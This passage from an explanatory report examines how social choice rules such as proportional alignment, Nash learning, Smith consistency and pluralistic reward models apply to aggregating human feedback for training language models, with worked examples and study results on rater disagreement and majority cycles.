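The method is vulnerable to clones, however. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the developer adds nine more versions of A that raters cannot tell apart. Each version has a u of 0.5, because it splits the vote evenly with the others, and B's u is still 0.4. B's probability drops from 40 to 7 per cent. If there were ten versions of B instead, A's probability would be 13 per cent, although most raters prefer A to B. Since language models produce many near-duplicates, a developer would have to group similar outputs before using this method.

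### Testing the proportional method

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people preferred the recommended film to a random one (the win rate), and the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first places (α):

| | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | 77.8% | 0 |
| **Nash learning** | 77.1% | 0 |
| **Proportional method** | 59.9% | 0.49 |

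Proportionality therefore leads to a large loss on this measure. A group gained 6.1 percentage points on average by misreporting under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a slightly sharpened version of the proportional method.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional method had a win rate of 62 per cent against the original model and an α of 0.09. Direct preference optimization had a win rate of 86 per cent and an α of essentially 0.

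In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 simulated two groups of raters with shares of 80 and 20 per cent. When the groups differed over expertise (answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student), α was 0.14 with the proportional method and 0.13 with direct preference optimization. When they differed over friendliness, the figures were 0.50 and 0.38. In theory, α should be 1 when there are only two kinds of output, so these models fell far short. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because GPT-4.1 also classified the answers by group. The evidence that the proportional method works in large models is weak so far.

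### Why proportionality conflicts with majority axioms

Any positive α is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, Condorcet consistency requires B to get no probability, while proportional alignment requires it to get some. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a compromise rule that multiplies each u by exp(t · u) before rescaling. The rule is proportional at t = 0 and approaches a Condorcet-consistent rule as t grows. For the five raters, it selects A 92 per cent of the time at t = 10.

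A single text is unlikely to beat every other possible text by majority, but the conflict also arises with sets of outputs. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty group of outputs in which every member beats every output outside the group. *Jackpot!* suggests that, for a request to summarise the French Revolution, this set might contain many good summaries. **Smith consistency** requires a rule to give all the probability to the Smith set. Maximal lotteries satisfy it, because a lottery that sometimes selected an outside output would lose to the same lottery restricted to the set. Under any Smith-consistent rule, a minority whose favourites all lie outside the set has no chance of getting any of them.

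Smith consistency also conflicts with preference matching, which requires the model to reproduce the raters' odds. When a Bradley–Terry model fits the shares and one output has the highest reward, that output beats all the others and is the only member of the Smith set. Smith consistency then requires the model to give it all the probability, but preference matching requires every output to have some. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study both axioms in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* and, according to Kim and colleagues, show that Nash learning generally cannot match preferences exactly.

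### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also represent disagreement among raters with several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, fits a small collection of them, each with a weight. The collection is *pairwise calibrated* if, for each pair of outputs, the total weight of the reward models that score one output higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. The developer doesn't need to know who the raters are or sort them into groups.

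For the five raters, the only solution gives 60 per cent weight to a reward that ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and 40 per cent to one that ranks B ≻ C ≻ A. If the developer trains a policy on each reward and picks one at random with those weights for each conversation, users get A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The developer could instead show both answers or let users choose a policy. Letting users choose seems better than either kind of lottery when the disagreement is about taste, because people who dislike frankness can avoid it entirely.

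Calibration does not always identify the right collection, because different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. In the ambiguous example above, a calibrated collection might or might not include a reward that puts B first.

### How much average welfare does each rule lose?

Proportionality and majority rule both ignore how much each person gains or loses. Suppose each rater's reward for an output lies between 0 and 1, and welfare is again the average across raters. Comparisons don't fully reveal these rewards, so no rule can always find the output with the highest welfare. A rule's **distortion** is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the rule achieves, over all rewards that could have produced the same comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that the rule might achieve only a fifth of the best achievable welfare.

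Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model in which the difference in reward is multiplied by a number η. This number measures how reliably raters pick the output they value more. For large η, Halpern and colleagues report these results:

- RLHF without a penalty for drifting has a distortion of at least about η, and at most a constant times η².
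- Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2.
- If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee less than about η/2.

An example with η = 10 shows where η/2 comes from. Suppose 31 per cent of raters value B at 1 and A at 0, while 69 per cent value A at 0.1 and B at 0. The first group almost always chooses B. The second group's preference is so weak that it chooses A only 73 per cent of the time, but this is enough for A to win 50.4 per cent of all comparisons. Nash learning therefore always selects A, for a welfare of 0.069. B would have given 0.31, about 4.5 times as much, which is close to the η/2 limit of 5.

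In this example, even a coin toss would do better, with a welfare of 0.19. Choosing at random among m outputs always achieves at least 1/m of the best welfare, or half when there are two outputs, so the claim that no rule can beat η/2 can only apply to cases with more than about η/2 outputs. Language models normally have that many possible outputs, but when a developer has already narrowed the choice to a few, Nash learning may not be the safest rule for welfare.

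Nash learning keeps its guarantee when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, provided we compare it only with policies that stay equally close to that model. This gives it an advantage over RLHF in the worst case, but doesn't guarantee higher welfare on every profile. If each of the five raters values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, as in earlier examples, Nash learning selects A although B would give higher welfare.

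## Do axioms written for elections fit real feedback on AI outputs?

The five raters behave like voters because they all see the same three outputs and each gives a complete ranking. Real feedback on AI outputs is much less tidy, so a theorem about elections may not apply to it.

### Where feedback differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and every voter can rank all of them. In RLHF, the possible outputs are unlimited and each rater sees only a few, often in response to hand-picked prompts. Each output is also judged by only a few raters, who may not represent the population. An election has to produce a winner, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged. Policy training then turns those scores into probabilities, so there may be no single winner.

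With so few raters per pair, unanimity is weak evidence that the wider population agrees. If one person judges each pair, every recorded comparison is unanimous. Three raters drawn at random from a population that splits 70–30 will all agree 37 per cent of the time, and about one in 14 of those agreements will be on the minority's choice.

Dai and Fleisig also treat each prompt-response pair as an alternative, because a reward model can score any such pair. But raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so these comparisons can't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. An axiom about outputs for different prompts would need another kind of data.

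### Axioms with a tolerance

Dai and Fleisig restate three axioms for this setting. They assume linear raters, so that rater i gives output a the reward θᵢ · a. The axioms apply to the whole population of raters and to every possible output, including ones that nobody has judged. Since tiny differences may not matter, each axiom has a tolerance ε. Writing f for the learned reward, they are:

- **Unanimity.** If every rater's reward for a exceeds their reward for b by more than ε, then f(a) must exceed f(b) by more than ε.
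- **Condorcet consistency.** If the raters' average reward for a exceeds their average reward for b by more than ε, then f(a) must exceed f(b) by more than ε.
- **Consistency.** If fitting f to any sufficiently large group of raters puts a ahead of b by more than ε, then fitting it to the whole population must do so too.

The tolerance ε stops small errors on near-copies from counting as violations of unanimity, but the same error on a larger scale still counts. In the reversal worked through in an earlier section, all three raters valued c′ above c by 0.1, but the fitted reward put c′ below c by 0.04. This violates unanimity if ε is 0. If ε is 0.2, the axiom doesn't apply to that pair. It does apply to the unseen output at (−2, 1), which all three raters value above c by 2 but the fitted reward puts below c by 0.76.

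However, a larger ε also requires a larger margin in the fit. If every rater values a above b by 0.3 and the fit puts a ahead by only 0.1, the fit has the right order but violates unanimity at ε = 0.2. The tolerance also assumes that a difference of 0.2 means the same for every rater, which raises the earlier problem of comparing strength of preference between people.

Condorcet consistency changes the most, because the restated axiom is about average welfare rather than majorities, despite its name. If each of the five raters again values the outputs at 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, B's average is 1.4 and A's is 1.2. With ε = 0.1, the restated axiom requires B to rank above A, although A is the Condorcet winner. With ε = 0.3, it allows either order. Averaging the raters' weights satisfies the restated axiom for every ε and also satisfies unanimity.

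The third axiom is a version of what this report calls separability. Every rule satisfies the axiom as written, because the whole population is a sufficiently large group. A more useful version would apply whenever the population divides into two groups that each put a ahead by more than ε. Bradley–Terry can fail that version even with equal numbers of comparisons. Suppose two equal groups both value a above b by 1, but one values c 10 below b and the other values it 10 above b. If their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, an unrestricted fit to either group puts a ahead of b by 1, but a fit to both puts a ahead by only 0.63. The combined fit still orders a and b correctly, but it violates the more useful version of the axiom at ε = 0.8.

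Dai and Fleisig say that other axioms, such as majority consistency and resolvability (the requirement that a rule produce no ties), have no clear equivalent because choosing one winner is no longer the main aim. They also consider strategy-proofness less pressing when there are very many outputs and the result is a set of scores. But when β is large, the trained policy nearly always gives one output, so raters can still have a reason to rank a rival output lower than they really judge it.

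Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue that whether an axiom matters depends on the application. Their example is *false-name-proofness*, which means nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. It matters for a vote over the internet but not for a meeting where people raise their hands. By the same reasoning, a developer who learns from anonymous users' ratings needs it far more than one who hires known raters.

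### How often do raters agree?

Endriss and Schmidtlein call the set of profiles that an axiom constrains its *scope*. With five raters and three outputs, PO constrains the 1,266 of 7,776 possible profiles (16 per cent) that contain a unanimous preference, and PMC constrains the 93 per cent that contain no majority cycle. With nine raters, PO constrains only about 1 per cent. These percentages give every profile equal weight, but real raters probably agree more often than that implies.

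*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged the same outputs. The prompts come mainly from real users. The paper counts an example as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported ties or only slight preferences. By this measure, 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 examples diverge. The other 76 per cent include those ties and slight preferences, so not all of them are unanimous.

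Some published figures on disagreement describe reward models rather than people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses votes from human annotators in three datasets, but in a fourth, PersonalLLM, the ten "annotators" are reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also counts some reward models' choices as votes.

It is hard to find a measurement of how quickly unanimity declines as raters are added, and the rate can't be inferred from small panels. If every pair splits 80–20, three raters agree 52 per cent of the time and ten raters 11 per cent. If instead everyone agrees on 36 per cent of pairs and the rest split evenly, three raters again agree 52 per cent of the time, but ten raters agree 36 per cent of the time. PO would therefore matter much more to a large panel in the second case.

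Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, and at least ten people judged the same responses for more than 2,500 prompts. For each of these prompts, a researcher could repeatedly draw two, three or more of the people at random and count how often they agree.

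### How often do majorities form cycles?

When no pair of outputs is tied, some reward function can match every majority verdict if and only if those verdicts contain no cycle. Starting from this fact, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles become almost certain as the number of outputs grows.

Checking every set of three outputs is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. If a cycle has more than three outputs and begins with x beating y and y beating z, it can't be the shortest. Either z beats x, and these three form a shorter cycle, or x beats z, and leaving out y gives a shorter cycle.

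In their model, each rater independently draws a ranking of n outputs. Every output has a positive weight λ, and the rater fills the ranking from the top, choosing each output from those left with a probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. With at least three raters and weights that stay within a fixed range, the theorem is

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

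where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ can depend on the number of raters and the range of weights.

The reason is that the outputs can be divided into separate sets of three. In this model, cycles occur independently across sets, and each set has at least some fixed chance of containing one, so the chance that none does shrinks exponentially as the number of sets grows. With five raters and equal weights, each set contains a cycle about 7 per cent of the time, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 51 per cent with 30 outputs and 91 per cent with 100.

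Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, even if one output has a larger weight than the rest. With three raters, an output with ten times the weight of each of its thousand rivals beats any given rival by majority about 98 per cent of the time, but loses to 23 of them on average.

They conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. This is too strong, because the cycles in their model result from having few raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model they use, a rater prefers x to y with probability λₓ/(λₓ + λ_y), where λ is an output's weight. The majority of a very large population would therefore rank outputs by weight, without any cycle. If three outputs have weights 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 2.5 per cent of the time, but 101 raters do so less than 0.1 per cent of the time.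 The theorem shows that small panels will usually produce cycles when there are many outputs. A cycle that persists however many raters take part requires lasting differences between groups, such as the three groups in earlier examples whose rankings form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers typically rank only a few responses, which makes cycles much less likely. When they randomly drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three outputs, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle.

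Real data have so far neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study as evidence that cycles occur, but it examined a large electorate, not feedback on AI. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test for language models, but it treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. It counts a subject as cyclic if any three of six measures produce a cycle among any three models. This gives cycles many chances to appear, and measures of accuracy and speed often conflict.

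Published counts of majority cycles among people who judge AI outputs are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, but each person named only a favourite among four responses, which doesn't show how they would order the other three. The deliberation data that Nasipuri and colleagues used would be better for counting cycles, because five people ranked the same four AI-written statements.

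### Does accuracy matter more than fairness?

On some prompts, one output is right. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy needs the correct answer rather than a fair compromise between raters. Suppose one rater is a doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time, and four others are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently. A majority vote of all five is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the developer should follow the doctor. In a weighted vote, the best weight for each rater is the logarithm of their odds of being right, which is 2.2 for the doctor and 0.4 for each of the others, so the four together could not outvote the doctor.

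This makes the doctor a dictator and violates equal treatment of raters. Conitzer and colleagues accept that a developer might give more weight to experienced raters, and they leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI. Endriss and Schmidtlein explain that an axiom in social choice theory is meant to be obviously desirable, rather than obviously true as in mathematical logic, and need not be desirable in every situation. Equal treatment is desirable when people have an equal claim to influence the result, but when the question is which answer is true, the raters' reliability matters instead. Following the doctor still satisfies PO in this example, because it never goes against all five raters.

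But many disagreements are about matters that the doctor's training doesn't settle, such as whether an answer about the drug should be gentler or more direct. The developer can check the facts first and then aggregate preferences between the accurate answers. It is risky to assume that a minority must be mistaken. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse the power to "correct" raters' answers by removing inconvenient feedback. They also point out that consulting a wide range of people can improve accuracy, because someone is more likely to notice what others missed.

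Even questions with no right answer may call for different rules. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda often works well but that important moral decisions might require majority rule. They contrast choosing the best way to explain a maths problem with choosing how to discuss a conspiracy theory.

### Do raters and prompts matter more than the rule?

All the axioms take the profile as given, so they place no limits on how a developer recruits raters. Suppose a share s of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and the rest rank B ≻ C ≻ A. Copeland puts A first when s is more than a half, and Borda does so when s is more than two-thirds. The two rules therefore pick different winners only when s is between a half and two-thirds. If s were 45 per cent among raters from one recruitment platform and 70 per cent among raters from another, switching platforms would change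 the winner under both rules.

The choice of which outputs to show raters can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never produces the religious reply, raters can't choose it and no rule can select it.

Their survey suggests that this problem is common. Nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among responses to 60 everyday prompts. Some responses expressed secular values and others traditional ones, and some emphasised self-expression and others economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression,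 and their range covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. (The main analysis leaves out the times when people chose an ordinary model's response, so it may understate how many were content with one.)

When the researchers sampled four responses independently from a model, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. They found that standard training methods could not learn these differences from PRISM, an earlier dataset designed to include diverse raters, because its responses were too similar. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset, adds that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries.

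This objection is partly right, since a good rule can't compensate for badly chosen raters or outputs. But the rule still matters, because better selection tends to reveal more disagreement. A developer that shows both religious and secular replies to a representative group still has to decide what to do when the group disagrees. Social choice theory can also help with selection. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives to give feedback.

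### Does personalisation remove the need for a rule?

If the three raters who like frankness get A and the other two get B, everyone gets their favourite and no vote is necessary. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that disagrees about where to eat and splits up between restaurants. Giving different people different outputs is also becoming technically feasible. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that adapt a shared reward model to each user from a few preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a preference-learning method from another 2026 paper to estimate individual preferences on 15 features for people in the Community Alignment data who had given at least 20 answers.

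For matters of taste, this is a good reason to avoid a single collective ranking. The reason doesn't hold when an output affects people other than the user. Someone who asks for a cruel message to a colleague may be delighted with the result, but the message may hurt the colleague. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must apply to all users. Conitzer and colleagues add that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could conflict.

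Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and some researchers have called for limits on it for this reason. Setting those limits would be a collective decision, as would choosing how a model treats new users before it has information about their preferences.
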